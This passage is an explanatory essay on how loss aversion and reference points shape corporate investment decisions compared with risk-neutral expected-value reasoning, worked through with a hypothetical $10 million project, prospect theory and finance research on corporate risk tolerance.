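# Loss Aversion and Risk Neutrality in Corporate Investment Decisions When the Odds Are the Same

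## One investment, two descriptions

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Risk neutrality means ranking options only by their average outcome, regardless of how far the actual outcome might fall from that average. According to finance theory, companies should be close to risk-neutral when they invest, but the people making the decisions are often loss-averse, and their choices can depend on what they count as a loss. Psychologists and economists have therefore closely studied choices in which the description changes but the costs, payoffs and odds stay the same. Many managers decide differently depending on the description, whereas a risk-neutral manager would make the same decision either way.

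A hypothetical company earned $100 million last year and has since lost a large customer. If it does nothing, it is certain to earn $75 million next year. Its managers could spend $10 million on a project with an even chance of restoring the missing $25 million or restoring nothing. Investing would leave the company with $90 million if the project works ($75 million plus $25 million, less the $10 million cost) and $65 million if it fails.

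The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For investing, that is half of $90 million plus half of $65 million, or $77.5 million. Refusing is worth $75 million, so investing is better by $2.5 million on average.

Two analysts describe the same project to the board, both accurately. The first measures outcomes against the $75 million forecast. Investing then looks like a gamble with money the company already has, since it could lose $10 million or gain a net $15 million, and refusing only gives up the chance to gain. The second analyst measures outcomes against last year's $100 million. Refusing then means accepting a certain shortfall of $25 million, and investing looks like a rescue attempt that would leave a shortfall of either $10 million or $35 million.

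### Where gains and losses start

The two analysts differ only in their reference point, the level against which a person judges an outcome to be a gain or a loss. The board could use other reference points, such as the $80 million that stock analysts might expect the company to earn, or zero profit if the directors care only about staying in profit. All amounts below are in millions of dollars.

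| Reference point | Refuse | Invest, project works | Invest, project fails | Average if investing | Advantage of investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing forecast (75) | 0 | +15 | −10 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| Last year's earnings (100) | −25 | −10 | −35 | −22.5 | 2.5 |
| Stock analysts' forecast (80) | −5 | +10 | −15 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Zero profit (0) | +75 | +90 | +65 | +77.5 | 2.5 |

The last column stays the same because a new reference point subtracts the same amount from every outcome, and that amount cancels out when a manager compares the two options. A risk-neutral manager therefore gains $2.5 million by investing, whichever memo they receive. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) mention that business students are commonly advised to think in terms of total assets rather than gains and losses, which has the same effect. They add that this advice is easier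 to give than to follow, because people find it more natural to think about changes than about totals.

A person's reference point is usually a state they have grown used to, but it can also come from expectations, social norms or aspirations, realistic or not, according to *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Companies have official versions of these reference points. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed and interviewed more than 400 financial executives, and asked which benchmarks matter when their company reports quarterly earnings. Most agreed that earnings in the same quarter of the previous year were important (85.1%), as were stock analysts' consensus forecast (73.5%), reporting a profit (65.2%) and the previous quarter's earnings (54.2%). Using company accounts,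 *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1999) found that companies managed their reported earnings to stay in profit, sustain recent performance and meet analysts' expectations.

So the second analyst's choice of last year's earnings is ordinary. The first analyst's choice is a little less ordinary, since a company's own do-nothing forecast may differ from what the stock market expects. Both studies, however, are about reporting earnings, which is different from choosing projects. An executive may watch last year's number because investors will punish a miss, and still judge each new project on its merits. The surveys show that executives think about these benchmarks, which makes it plausible that they would measure a project proposal against one of them.

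### What counts as taking a risk

In ordinary speech, a manager takes a risk by investing and avoids one by refusing. The technical terms also depend on expected value. *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) defines risk aversion as accepting a lower expected value in return for less risk, and risk seeking as accepting a lower expected value while adding risk. Risk neutrality means maximizing expected value. The paper's example is a $1,000 investment with a 20% chance of returning $10,000 and an 80% chance of returning nothing. Accepting it is not risk-seeking, even though it will probably fail, because the average return is $2,000.

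By the same standard, a manager who takes the invented project is behaving as a risk-neutral person would. One who refuses is risk-averse and gives up $2.5 million of expected value for certainty. Investing would be risk-seeking only if the chance of success were below 40%, the break-even point at which the expected payoff ($25 million times 0.4) equals the $10 million cost. If the chance were 30% instead of 50%, for example, investing would leave the company with $72.5 million on average, and a manager who still went ahead would be giving up $2.5 million of expected value for a chance of recovery.

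Companies seldom get their money back within the year, so financial managers use net present value, which takes account of time. It is the value today of a project's expected future cash flows, less what the project costs. Managers discount each future payment at a yearly rate, roughly the return that investors could earn elsewhere on a similar investment. Suppose the company spends the $10 million today, the uncertain $25 million arrives a year later and the rate is 10%. The expected payment of $12.5 million is then worth about $11.4 million today, and the project has a net present value of about $1.4 million. If the company had to wait three years, the net present value would fall to about minus $0.6 million, and the risk-neutral manager would reject the project. The invented example avoids these calculations by treating earnings as cash and putting everything in the same year. Net present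 value doesn't depend on the reference point either.

### Weighing a loss, redescribing it, and really having one

People who write about this subject tend to run three different things together, and the example can pull them apart.

Loss aversion can affect the decision on a single project even when the project is described in only one way. Measured from the forecast, the project is a mixed gamble, one that can end in either a gain or a loss. The manager has to weigh a possible $15 million gain against a possible $10 million loss, and one who counts losses double will refuse. Kahneman and Tversky's evidence for loss aversion also comes from mixed gambles. Most of the undergraduates they asked refused to stake $10 on a coin toss unless they stood to win at least $30. The students' stakes were far smaller than a company's, but the project's ratio of 15 to 10 would have fallen well short for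 most of them. Koller, Lovallo and Williams (2011), in *A bias against investment?*, call loss aversion a central part of what people commonly mean by risk aversion. That seems right, but a manager might also refuse because each extra million matters less than the one before, an idea that goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738.

That older kind of risk aversion has a property worth spelling out. Write *u*(*x*) for how much the manager values ending the year with earnings of *x* million dollars. The manager invests if

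½ *u*(90) + ½ *u*(65) > *u*(75)

and refuses if the inequality runs the other way. The reference point appears nowhere in it. So a manager who cares only about final earnings may be as timid as you like and will still give both analysts the same answer. A refusal, on its own, can't tell an observer whether the manager is loss-averse or just cautious. A refusal of the first memo followed by acceptance of the second is much more informative.

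That switch is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes and odds differently. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration concerned a disease that would kill 600 people. They told one group of students that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under program A, 400 people would die, which is the same as saving 200 of the 600. Under program B, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble.

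Both programs in the disease problem save the same number of lives on average, so a risk-neutral person would have no reason to prefer either, and neither majority gave up any expected lives. For the company, however, investing is better on average. A board that says no to the first memo and yes to the second gives up an expected $2.5 million by saying no.

The third thing is the reflection effect, which combines risk aversion in choices among gains with risk seeking in choices among losses. Kahneman and Tversky report that a large majority of people prefer a sure $800 to an 85% chance of winning $1,000, even though the gamble is worth $850 on average. When the gains become losses, a large majority prefer an 85% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $800, even though the gamble loses $850 on average. In a corporate version, one company can accept $8 million to settle a lawsuit or go to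 court with an 85% chance of winning $10 million. Another can pay $8 million to settle or go to court with an 85% chance of having to pay $10 million. The companies would show the reflection effect if the first settled and the second went to court. The first company stands to gain money and the second to lose it, so these are different choices rather than one choice described in two ways.

Reflection effects and framing effects are easy to confuse because Tversky and Kahneman use people's different attitudes to gains and losses to explain the disease result. Rewording the problem moves the reference point, so the same outcomes become losses instead of gains and people treat them accordingly. The result therefore depends on both the reflection effect and the rewording. Fagley's (1993) *A Note Concerning Reflection Effects Versus Framing Effects* corrected an article in a psychology journal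 that had labeled framing effects as reflection effects, and added that the evidence for both was more variable than the article's readers might suppose.

Comparing shrinking companies with growing ones does not isolate the effect of a description, because the companies' situations also differ. A shrinking company may have more debt, less cash and worse projects to choose from. So if its managers take more risks than managers of growing companies, the cause may not be a description like the one in the second memo.

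### Which option carries the loss

In the example, whether talk of losses favors caution depends on which option carries the loss. "We could lose $10 million on this" attaches the loss to investing and is a reason to refuse. "We will be $25 million down if we sit still" attaches it to refusing and is a reason to invest. Both sentences are true, so a claim that "loss framing" makes managers bolder, or more timid, means little unless it specifies which option carried the loss.

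Tversky and Kahneman argue that a difference between two options matters more to people when they see it as a disadvantage of one than when they see it as an advantage of the other. In an example they take from the economist Richard Thaler, shops wanted to charge credit-card users more than cash customers, and representatives of the card industry asked that the difference be called a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge. The prices were the same under either name, but people who pay by card experience a surcharge as a loss and a cash discount as a gain they miss, which they mind less.

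Relabeling can also make a sure loss easier to accept. In studies of insurance that Tversky and Kahneman cite, more people preferred a certain loss to a larger but only probable one when the experimenters called the certain loss an insurance premium. A chief executive who wanted the board to leave the project alone could similarly describe the $25 million shortfall as a return to normal after an unusually good year. The shortfall would be just as large, but the board would no longer see it as a loss.

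The closest parallel to the company is a gambler described by Tversky and Kahneman, who has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. The bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10 when measured from the present, but when measured from the start of the day, it offers a chance to break even at the risk of ending $150 down instead of $140. Tversky and Kahneman expected the second view to encourage risk seeking, and cited an observation that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the crowd at the last race may differ from the crowd at the first. The wish to recover a loss can lead to a good or bad decision, depending on the odds. Racetracks keep a share of the money, so the typical bet loses on average, and the gambler who wants to get even is making a mistake. The manager who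 wants to get back to $100 million, however, is drawn toward a project that a risk-neutral person would pick anyway.

### Known odds and guessed odds

In the example, the chance of success is 50% by stipulation. Tversky and Kahneman likewise restricted their formal theory to choices with stated numerical probabilities, and noted that when people have to judge the probabilities themselves, vagueness about the odds can affect their choices in further ways. Economists often use "risk" when the odds are known and "uncertainty" or "ambiguity" when they aren't. Most corporate projects have unknown odds. Someone on the project team has to estimate the probability that a lost customer's business will come back, and that person may well want the project to go ahead.

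When the odds are guesses, two risk-neutral managers can disagree about the same investment. One accepts the official estimate of a 50% chance of success and invests. The other thinks the chance is closer to 35%, calculates an expected payoff of $8.75 million, which is less than the $10 million cost, and refuses. The second manager may look loss-averse to a colleague who accepts the official estimate, but the two managers disagree about the probability of success.

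When directors have to guess the odds, it is also harder to say that two descriptions are equivalent. A director who reads about a "recovery plan" may reasonably infer that the business was sound until recently and could be sound again, while one who reads about a "new venture" may infer the opposite. If the first puts the chance of success at 55% and the second at 35%, they will choose differently even if neither gives losses special weight. A strict test of framing has to rule out this effect of wording on beliefs about the project. Experimenters usually do so by printing the probabilities on the page, which gives their subjects information that managers almost never have.

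## Why finance theory asks companies to be nearly risk-neutral, and where that stops

Suppose the shares of the company that lost its large customer are worth $1 billion, and one shareholder owns $10,000 of them. The $10 million project would add $150 to that stake if it succeeded and take away $100 if it failed. If the shareholder also has $490,000 in 49 other companies, the failure would cost 0.02% of the portfolio. The executive who proposed the project, who works for only one company, can't spread the risk like this. *Are Firms Too Risk-Averse?*, a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, similarly says that investors can do well while some of their companies go broke, but top managers may fear that one failed project will give others a reason to replace them.

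Finance theory's case for near risk neutrality starts from the premise that managers should make shareholders richer. The rest of the argument depends mostly on how easily shareholders can spread their money across investments.

### From the shareholder to net present value

If a shareholder invested in 50 companies that each took on a project like this one, and the projects succeeded or failed independently, the typical swing would be 1.25% of the money invested in any one company but only about 0.18% of the whole portfolio, because good and bad results largely cancel out. Risks of this kind, such as a factory fire, a failed drug trial or a lost customer, are called diversifiable.

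Investors don't earn extra returns for bearing risk they could diversify away. If a share were cheap only because the company's future depended on one drug trial, investors with shares in dozens of other companies would buy it, because it would add little risk to their portfolios. Their buying would raise the price until the share was no longer cheap.

A recession is different, because it hurts most companies at once and owning more of them doesn't help. Investors want a reward for bearing market-wide risk, and a company takes account of it through the rate at which it discounts a project's expected cash flows. In the standard textbook model, the capital asset pricing model, that rate is

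required return = risk-free rate + β × (expected market return − risk-free rate),

where β (beta) measures how strongly the project's returns move with the stock market.

Suppose two projects each cost $10 million today and have an even chance of paying $25 million or nothing in three years. One is a treatment for a rare disease, which will work or fail whatever the economy does, so its β is zero. The other is a luxury hotel, which will fill up in a boom and stand empty in a slump, so its β is high, at 1.6. If the risk-free rate is 4% and investors expect the stock market to return 9%, the company should discount the treatment at 4% and the hotel at 12%. The treatment's net present value is then about $1.1 million, and the hotel's is about minus $1.1 million. A manager who looked only at the spread of outcomes would find them equally risky, and might well be more nervous about the treatment.

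Finance theory does ask companies to account for risk. In *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*, Bickel (2006) describes it as telling them to discount market-wide uncertainty at a rate set by the market, and to value diversifiable uncertainty at its expected value, discounted at the risk-free rate. The company then accepts any investment with a positive net present value. On this view, a company gains nothing by buying unrelated businesses to steady its profits, because its shareholders can diversify for themselves, probably more cheaply.

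### Twenty projects at once

Managers may find diversification easier to see inside their own company. In the Harvard Business Review article *Your Company Is Too Risk-Averse* (2020), Lovallo, Koller, Uhlaner and Kahneman imagine 20 independent projects that cost $10 million each. Each project has a 50% chance of returning $30 million and a 50% chance of returning nothing, which would lose its whole cost. The expected profit is $5 million per project, or $100 million on the total investment of $200 million.

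If *k* projects succeed, the overall profit in millions of dollars is 30*k* − 200, so the company loses money only if six or fewer succeed. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of success and failure, and 60,460 of them contain six or fewer successes, so the chance of an overall loss is about 6%. The other probabilities come from the same count.

| Overall result | Successes needed | Probability |
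|---|---|---|
| Loss | 6 or fewer | 6% |
| Profit of at least $40 million | 8 or more | 87% |
| Profit of at least $70 million | 9 or more | 75% |
| Profit of more than $100 million | 11 or more | 41% |

The article gets the 6% and the 41% right, but it gives 75% as the chance of making at least $40 million, when that is the chance of making at least $70 million. The mistake understates how good the set of projects is, so correcting it helps the article's case. In McKinsey's *What I learned from Daniel Kahneman*, one of the co-authors recalls their message as being that a project's own risk matters less than the risk it adds to the whole company.

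All of this holds only if the projects are independent. Rabin and Bazerman, who also want companies to be close to risk-neutral, warn that 100 bets on the same coin flip add up to a huge risk. If the 20 projects all rely on one new battery design, the company has an even chance of making $400 million or losing $200 million. The average profit is still $100 million, but the chance of a loss is back at 50%.

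Much weaker links between projects also make an overall loss more likely. Suppose each project has a 70% chance of success in a strong economy and a 30% chance in a weak one, and the two are equally likely. Each project still has a 50% chance of success, but the chance that the 20 together lose money rises from 6% to about 30%. The discount rate should reflect this shared exposure to the economy, because shareholders can't diversify it away. They can diversify away the risk of the battery design by owning companies that don't use it, though the company itself may not survive if the design fails.

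### A bet refused once and accepted a hundred times

Taking on twenty projects instead of one makes a loss less likely, so it may look safer, but it raises the largest possible loss from $10 million to $200 million. The economist Paul Samuelson thought people often overlooked this larger possible loss. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he describes offering some colleagues at lunch a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One turned it down because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but offered to take 100 such bets.

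The 100 bets are worth $5,000 on average, and the colleague would lose money only with 33 or fewer wins. Rabin and Bazerman put the chance of that at 1 in 700, but the correct figure is about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson still considered the answer a mistake. A loss is unlikely but possible, and it could be as large as $10,000.

Samuelson's proof assumes that people maximize expected utility, the average of how much they value each possible level of final wealth. Suppose someone has made 99 bets and must decide whether to make a 100th. If they would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the first 99 could have produced, they prefer stopping at 99 to making all 100. By the same reasoning, they prefer 98 bets to 99, and so on down to none. So anyone who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series could produce must also refuse the whole series.

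The proof depends on the word "always". Before the last toss, the colleague could be anywhere from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer, and would have to dislike a single bet at every point in that range. Samuelson writes in his last footnote that a long series may be worth taking if single bets become acceptable to a richer person and losses are not infinitely painful to a poorer one.

One kind of preference meets the condition exactly. Let a person value a change in wealth of *x* dollars at

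*u*(*x*) = −e^(−*x*/*R*),

where *R* is a fixed risk tolerance, so that a larger *R* means less caution. Each independent bet then multiplies expected utility by the same factor. With an *R* of $200 the factor for Samuelson's bet is about 1.008. Because utility is negative here, a factor above 1 makes the person worse off. After 100 bets the factor is about 2.3, and this person would pay up to $165 to get out of a series that wins $5,000 on average.

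Economists still disagree about how widely the theorem applies. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with maximizing expected utility, and called it "quite usual". Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, replied that Ross's conditions exclude people whose risk aversion falls steadily as they get richer, as economists usually assume it does. Whelan found that these people generally need more wealth to accept more bets. With one common utility function, a person needs wealth of at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and at least $1,103 to accept 11.

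Whelan's result supports Samuelson's logic, but the wealth thresholds are tiny. Wealth here includes future earnings, so even at 1963 prices a professor would have been far above both and should have accepted the single bet as well as the series. Ordinary caution about total wealth probably doesn't explain why the colleague refused the single bet.

Samuelson points out that an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the range of its possible losses. Owners become safer when more of them share the same ships. His colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1, which would have subdivided the risk instead of adding to it. Similarly, a company that takes on 20 projects adds risks, while its shareholders subdivide them by each owning a small part of many companies. The shareholders' diversification is therefore a stronger argument for risk neutrality than the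 company's number of projects.

### What refusing small bets implies

In 2000, Matthew Rabin generalized the doubt about ordinary caution with his calibration theorem, which shows what refusing a modest bet implies about large bets under the same utility function. Suppose someone maximizes expected utility, values each extra dollar less than the one before, and at any level of wealth would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. That person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money, however large.

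Let the utility lost with the first $100 be one unit. Since the person refuses the bet, the first $110 of winnings is worth at most one unit. The person would refuse again if they were already $110 richer, so the next $110 is worth no more than the $100 just below it, which is worth at most 10/11 of a unit. Each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the last, so the total winnings, however large, are worth at most 11 units.

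Successive losses reduce utility by increasing amounts. The first and second $100 lost each reduce it by at least one unit. A person who is $200 poorer would also refuse the bet, so the third and fourth each reduce it by at least 1.1 units, the fifth and sixth by at least 1.21, and so on. Losing $1,000 therefore reduces utility by at least 12.2 units, which no prize can outweigh.

Rabin and Bazerman ask readers to imagine managing a $2 billion business and considering a project with an even chance of raising profits by $1.1 million or losing $1 million. A manager who would refuse the project however rich or poor the company was, out of caution about its total wealth, would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $10 million or gaining $100 billion. No sensible board would refuse the second bet, so something other than caution about total wealth must explain refusing the first.

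Rabin and Thaler (2001), in *Anomalies*, concluded that the declining value of additional wealth can't plausibly explain noticeable caution over moderate stakes. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments also apply to general alternatives to expected utility theory.

Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, credits the economists Cox and Sadiraj with a reply to Rabin's argument. The argument applies to people who value their total wealth, but not to people who value the income from each bet separately. This is correct, but a manager who values each project's income separately no longer judges projects by the company's final earnings, and so can again be swayed by how the two analysts describe them.

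### Costs that make risk matter

Even though investors can diversify fire risk, sprinklers are still worth buying when they reduce a company's expected losses by more than they cost. Stulz (2024) gives an example in *Risk, the Limits of Financial Risk Management, and Corporate Resilience*. If a fire has a 5% chance of happening and would cost $1 billion without sprinklers but $100 million with them, a $5 million sprinkler system saves $45 million on average, for a net gain of $40 million. Shareholders can't get that money back by diversifying or by taking fire precautions of their own.

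Stulz assumes throughout that shareholders are risk-neutral. Risk still matters to them when a bad outcome triggers further losses, which economists call deadweight costs. Suppose a change in the exchange rate has a 20% chance of costing a company $10 million and a 20% chance of earning it $10 million. On average, the company neither gains nor loses. But if the loss would also force it to give up an investment worth $5 million, the exposure costs $1 million on average, and the company should pay to remove it if doing so costs less than that.

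The company with the lost customer could be in the same position. Suppose its bank requires earnings of at least $70 million, and falling short would cost $6 million in fees and lost orders. A failed project would then leave the company with $59 million instead of $65 million, so investing would be worth $74.5 million on average, compared with $75 million for refusing. A risk-neutral manager should refuse. The $70 million threshold matters because falling below it costs the company $6 million, whichever analyst's description the manager uses.

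Financial distress hurts a company well before bankruptcy, as customers stop trusting its warranties, suppliers withdraw credit, and employees look for safer jobs. Bickel cites estimates that put the total cost of distress at 10% to 20% of a company's value. Rabin and Bazerman accept a small amount of risk aversion where a company's survival is at stake, though they present this partly as a concession to the politics between owners and managers. Some risk aversion is justified even without that concession, because shareholders also lose money when a company is in distress.

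Near bankruptcy, however, shareholders can also have an incentive to take risks. They can lose only what they have invested, so if a company's debts exceed its assets, a long shot that loses money on average may still benefit them and hurt the lenders. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from a manager gambling to get back to last year's earnings.

Companies also have reason to protect their cash. *Risk Management* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1993) starts from the observation that if outside money costs more than a company's own, the company benefits from having enough of its own when good investments come along. Issuing new shares is expensive partly because investors suspect that managers sell them when the price is too high. *A Framework for Risk Management*, the same economists' version for managers, reports that share prices fall by about 3% on average when companies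 issue stock.

Their example is an invented drug company, Omega, that will not borrow or sell shares to pay for research. It would like to spend $200 million, which would produce future cash flows worth $290 million today. Spending only $100 million would produce cash flows worth $160 million. Omega sells heavily abroad, so its cash depends on the dollar's exchange rate. The three exchange-rate scenarios are equally likely. Omega can hedge with currency trades that offset the swings and gain or lose nothing on average. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

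| Dollar | Cash without hedge | Research spending without hedge | Value without hedge | Value with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 100 | 100 | 160 | 290 |
| Stable | 200 | 200 | 290 | 290 |
| Falls | 300 | 200 | 390 | 290 |
| Average | 200 | 167 | 280 | 290 |

Hedging leaves Omega's average cash at $200 million but adds $10 million to its average value, because the company never has to cut good research. A manager who hedges here is maximizing expected value, even though the choice looks cautious.

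Taxes work in a similar way when profits face a higher rate than losses. If a company pays 20% on profits and gets nothing back for losses, an even chance of earning $30 million or losing $10 million brings an average tax bill of $3 million, while a certain profit of $10 million brings a bill of only $2 million. In practice the effect is small. According to research that Bickel cites, three-quarters of companies would save no tax by smoothing their income, and among those whose tax schedule penalizes swings in income, a 5% cut in volatility would save less than $125,000 a year on average.

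### How much risk a company should tolerate

The remaining reason for caution is that some owners are not diversified, as when a founder has everything in one company. Decision analysts, who advise companies on such choices, express this caution as a risk tolerance, the *R* in the formula above. It is roughly the largest amount for which a person would accept an even chance of winning that amount or losing half of it. Samuelson's colleague refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, so his risk tolerance was less than about $200.

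Analysts have proposed several rules of thumb for setting a company's risk tolerance. One uses a quarter of an exploration unit's annual budget, another a sixth of the book value of shareholders' equity (its value in the company's accounts), and a third a fifth of the shares' market value. The one-sixth rule came from assessments at three oil and chemical companies in the 1970s, when shares in all three sold for less than book value. Bickel applied the rules to ExxonMobil's 2005 figures and got $0.24 billion, $18.5 billion and $70.4 billion, respectively. The highest result is almost 300 times the lowest, so the rules are very unlikely to measure the same thing.

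Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, objected to the usual way analysts estimate a company's risk tolerance, which is to interview its managers. Managers have a legal duty of loyalty to shareholders and should set their personal stakes aside, so Smith worked out what shareholders would want. A shareholder with a risk tolerance of $100,000 and $10,000 invested in a company worth $10 billion owns one-millionth of it, and so would want the company to act as if its risk tolerance were a million times their own, or $100 billion.

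More generally, if a shareholder's risk tolerance is a fraction *p* of their wealth, and they have put a fraction *f* of that wealth into a company with shares worth *V*, they would want the company to have a risk tolerance of *V* × *p*/*f*. For a shareholder whose risk tolerance is a sixth of their wealth, Smith's formula gives:

| Share of wealth in the company | Risk tolerance the shareholder would want |
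|---|---|
| 1% | 17 times the company's value |
| 5% | 3.3 times |
| 10% | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 0.33 times |
| 100% | 0.17 times |

Smith concluded that a company with reasonably diversified shareholders should have a risk tolerance at least equal to its market value. For ExxonMobil in 2005, that minimum would have been about $352 billion, five times the highest rule-of-thumb estimate.

A manager can account for risk by subtracting a charge from a project's expected value. For modest risks the charge is about σ²/(2*R*), where *R* is risk tolerance and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely outcomes spread around their average. The project in the running example has an expected gain of $2.5 million and a standard deviation of $12.5 million. If the $1 billion company follows Smith's minimum, the charge is about $78,000, too little to affect the decision. For a founder whose entire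 wealth is in the company and whose risk tolerance is a sixth of that wealth, the charge is about $470,000, so the founder should still invest. But a division with a $100 million budget that applied the quarter-of-budget rule would reject the project, because its charge of about $3.1 million exceeds the expected gain.

If the project were ten times as large, the founder should refuse it, but a company following Smith's minimum should still accept. Smith therefore concludes that large companies should be close to risk-neutral about all but the largest diversifiable risks, and that managers may need to consult shareholders or even hold a vote when the stakes are significant.

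Smith does not accept every step of the textbook argument. In a model with three shareholders who trade shares in a single company, a gamble with an even chance of $5 million or nothing would sell for only $1.8 million, even though all three shareholders would rather keep it than receive a certain $2 million. Managers who maximized market value would choose the $2 million and leave every owner worse off. This conflict disappears when people can hedge every risk in the market. Still, the example shows that the case for near risk neutrality can rest on shareholders' interests without assuming that market prices always reflect them.

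Bickel tested whether the costs of distress and outside finance could justify the lower rules of thumb by calculating how cautious a risk-neutral company should appear once it counts those costs. In the main case, a company with debts equal to 35% of its expected value would lose 20% of that value if it fell into distress. The resulting risk tolerance was 5.6 times the company's value, and about four times even under extreme assumptions. Costly outside finance also justified little caution in most cases, although the effect was stronger for companies that had to issue shares. Bickel chose figures to suit large public companies, so a small, indebted business could have good reason to be more careful.

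Bickel found that managers' own exposure to company risk gave the published rules somewhat more support, but justified them only in part. Shareholders want managers to own stock so that they will work harder, but risk-averse managers want higher pay for holding a risky asset, and that pay is a real cost to shareholders. Smith explains the gap between theory and practice differently. A manager whose risk tolerance is a sixth of their wealth, and whose wealth is all in the company, would want the company's risk tolerance to be a sixth of its value, which is close to what executives report in interviews. But Smith doubts that most managers knowingly put themselves first. Smith thinks they try to do what is best for shareholders but weigh losses too heavily and look at each project alone, and that the way companies evaluate them reinforces both habits.

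## Loss aversion: the model and its measured size

Smith suspects that managers weigh losses too heavily. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes how people choose among risky options, not how they should. It measures how heavily people weigh losses with the loss-aversion coefficient, λ (lambda), which is the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain. At the company that lost its large customer, a manager who reads the description that starts from the forecast will refuse the $10 million project if their λ is above about 1.5 and invest if it is lower. Researchers have estimated λ hundreds of times, but the averages in two broad reviews of their work fall on opposite sides of 1.5.

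### The value function

If *x* is an outcome's distance from the reference point, prospect theory's most common formula for its value is

*v*(*x*) = *x*^α for a gain, and *v*(*x*) = −λ(−*x*)^α for a loss.

The reference point determines which half of the formula applies, and λ appears only in the half for losses. A λ of 1 gives gains and losses equal weight. Economists call someone with a λ below 1 loss-tolerant.

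The exponent α is usually a little below 1, which gives the theory its third part, diminishing sensitivity. Each extra million matters less the further the outcome is from the reference point. With an α of 0.88, doubling a gain from $10 million to $20 million raises its value by only 84%, and doubling a loss makes it only 84% worse. In the model, diminishing sensitivity produces the reflection effect. It resembles Bernoulli's idea about the declining value of money, except that the decline starts at the reference point and applies to both gains and losses.

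Loss aversion also avoids the problem that Rabin's calibration theorem raised for ordinary caution. With an α of 1, someone with a λ of 1.2 refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, because the loss weighs as much as a $120 gain. The same person accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,300. The first refusal doesn't imply absurd refusals of larger bets, because the extra weight on losses is applied anew from each reference point instead of compounding as the person's wealth changes. In this model, Samuelson's colleague, who would have felt a $100 loss more than a $200 gain, had a λ above 2.

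Caution from loss aversion doesn't fade as the stakes shrink, unlike caution about total wealth. A manager whose λ leads them to refuse the $10 million project would also refuse a $10,000 project with the same proportions, if they judged it by itself.

### The project from four reference points

The arithmetic is simplest when α is 1, so that values follow straight lines. Measured from the $75 million forecast, refusing is worth zero and investing is worth

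½ × 15 − ½ × λ × 10 = 7.5 − 5λ,

which is positive only if λ is below 1.5. Measured from last year's $100 million, refusing is worth −25λ and investing is worth

−½ × λ × 10 − ½ × λ × 35 = −22.5λ.

Every outcome is now a loss, so λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The manager invests regardless of their λ. A manager with a λ above 1.5 therefore says no to one analyst and yes to the other.

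Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a λ of 2.25 and an α of 0.88, lead to the same two decisions. Measured from the forecast, investing is worth −3.1 and refusing is worth zero. Measured from last year's earnings, investing is worth −34.2 and refusing −38.2. These figures are in units of value, not dollars, because the value function is curved. The table adds the other two reference points from the opening example.

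| Reference point | Invests if α is 1 and | Invests if α is 0.88 and | Decision with the 1992 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing forecast (75) | λ is below 1.5 | λ is below 1.43 | Refuse |
| Last year's earnings (100) | λ has any value | λ has any value | Invest |
| Stock analysts' forecast (80) | λ is below 2 | λ is below 2.92 | Invest |
| Zero profit (0) | λ has any value | λ has any value | Invest |

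This manager refuses only when outcomes are measured against the do-nothing forecast. Measured against the stock analysts' forecast, refusing is already a $5 million loss, so a manager has to be more loss-averse to prefer it. The curve of the value function matters most in that row, where a manager with a λ of 2.25 would refuse if the function were made of straight lines.

The lowest chance of success a manager would accept shows how far each description moves them from risk neutrality. A risk-neutral manager invests if the chance is above 40%. With the 1992 estimates, a manager who judges results against the forecast requires at least 61%, while one who judges them against last year's earnings accepts 38%. Nearly all of the difference comes from excessive caution under the forecast description. In this example, the wish to get back to last year's level makes the manager slightly reckless,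 but much closer to risk-neutral than under the forecast description.

Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. People tend to act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, reproduced this pattern. On average, subjects valued a 10% chance of $25 at more than $2.50 and a 90% chance of $25 at less than $22.50. They weighted the chances the same way when the $25 was a loss, so they were cautious about unlikely losses and willing to gamble on likely ones. Weighting could make a manager too fond of a long shot or too afraid of a rare disaster. It matters much less for an even chance, and if the weights on a 50% gain and a 50% loss are equal, they cancel out of the forecast calculation.

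### When the board's own plan is the reference point

This leaves open which reference point a person will use. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006) that people compare what they get with what they recently expected to get. In their model, people who expected a gamble compare each outcome with every outcome the gamble could have produced, weighted by its probability.

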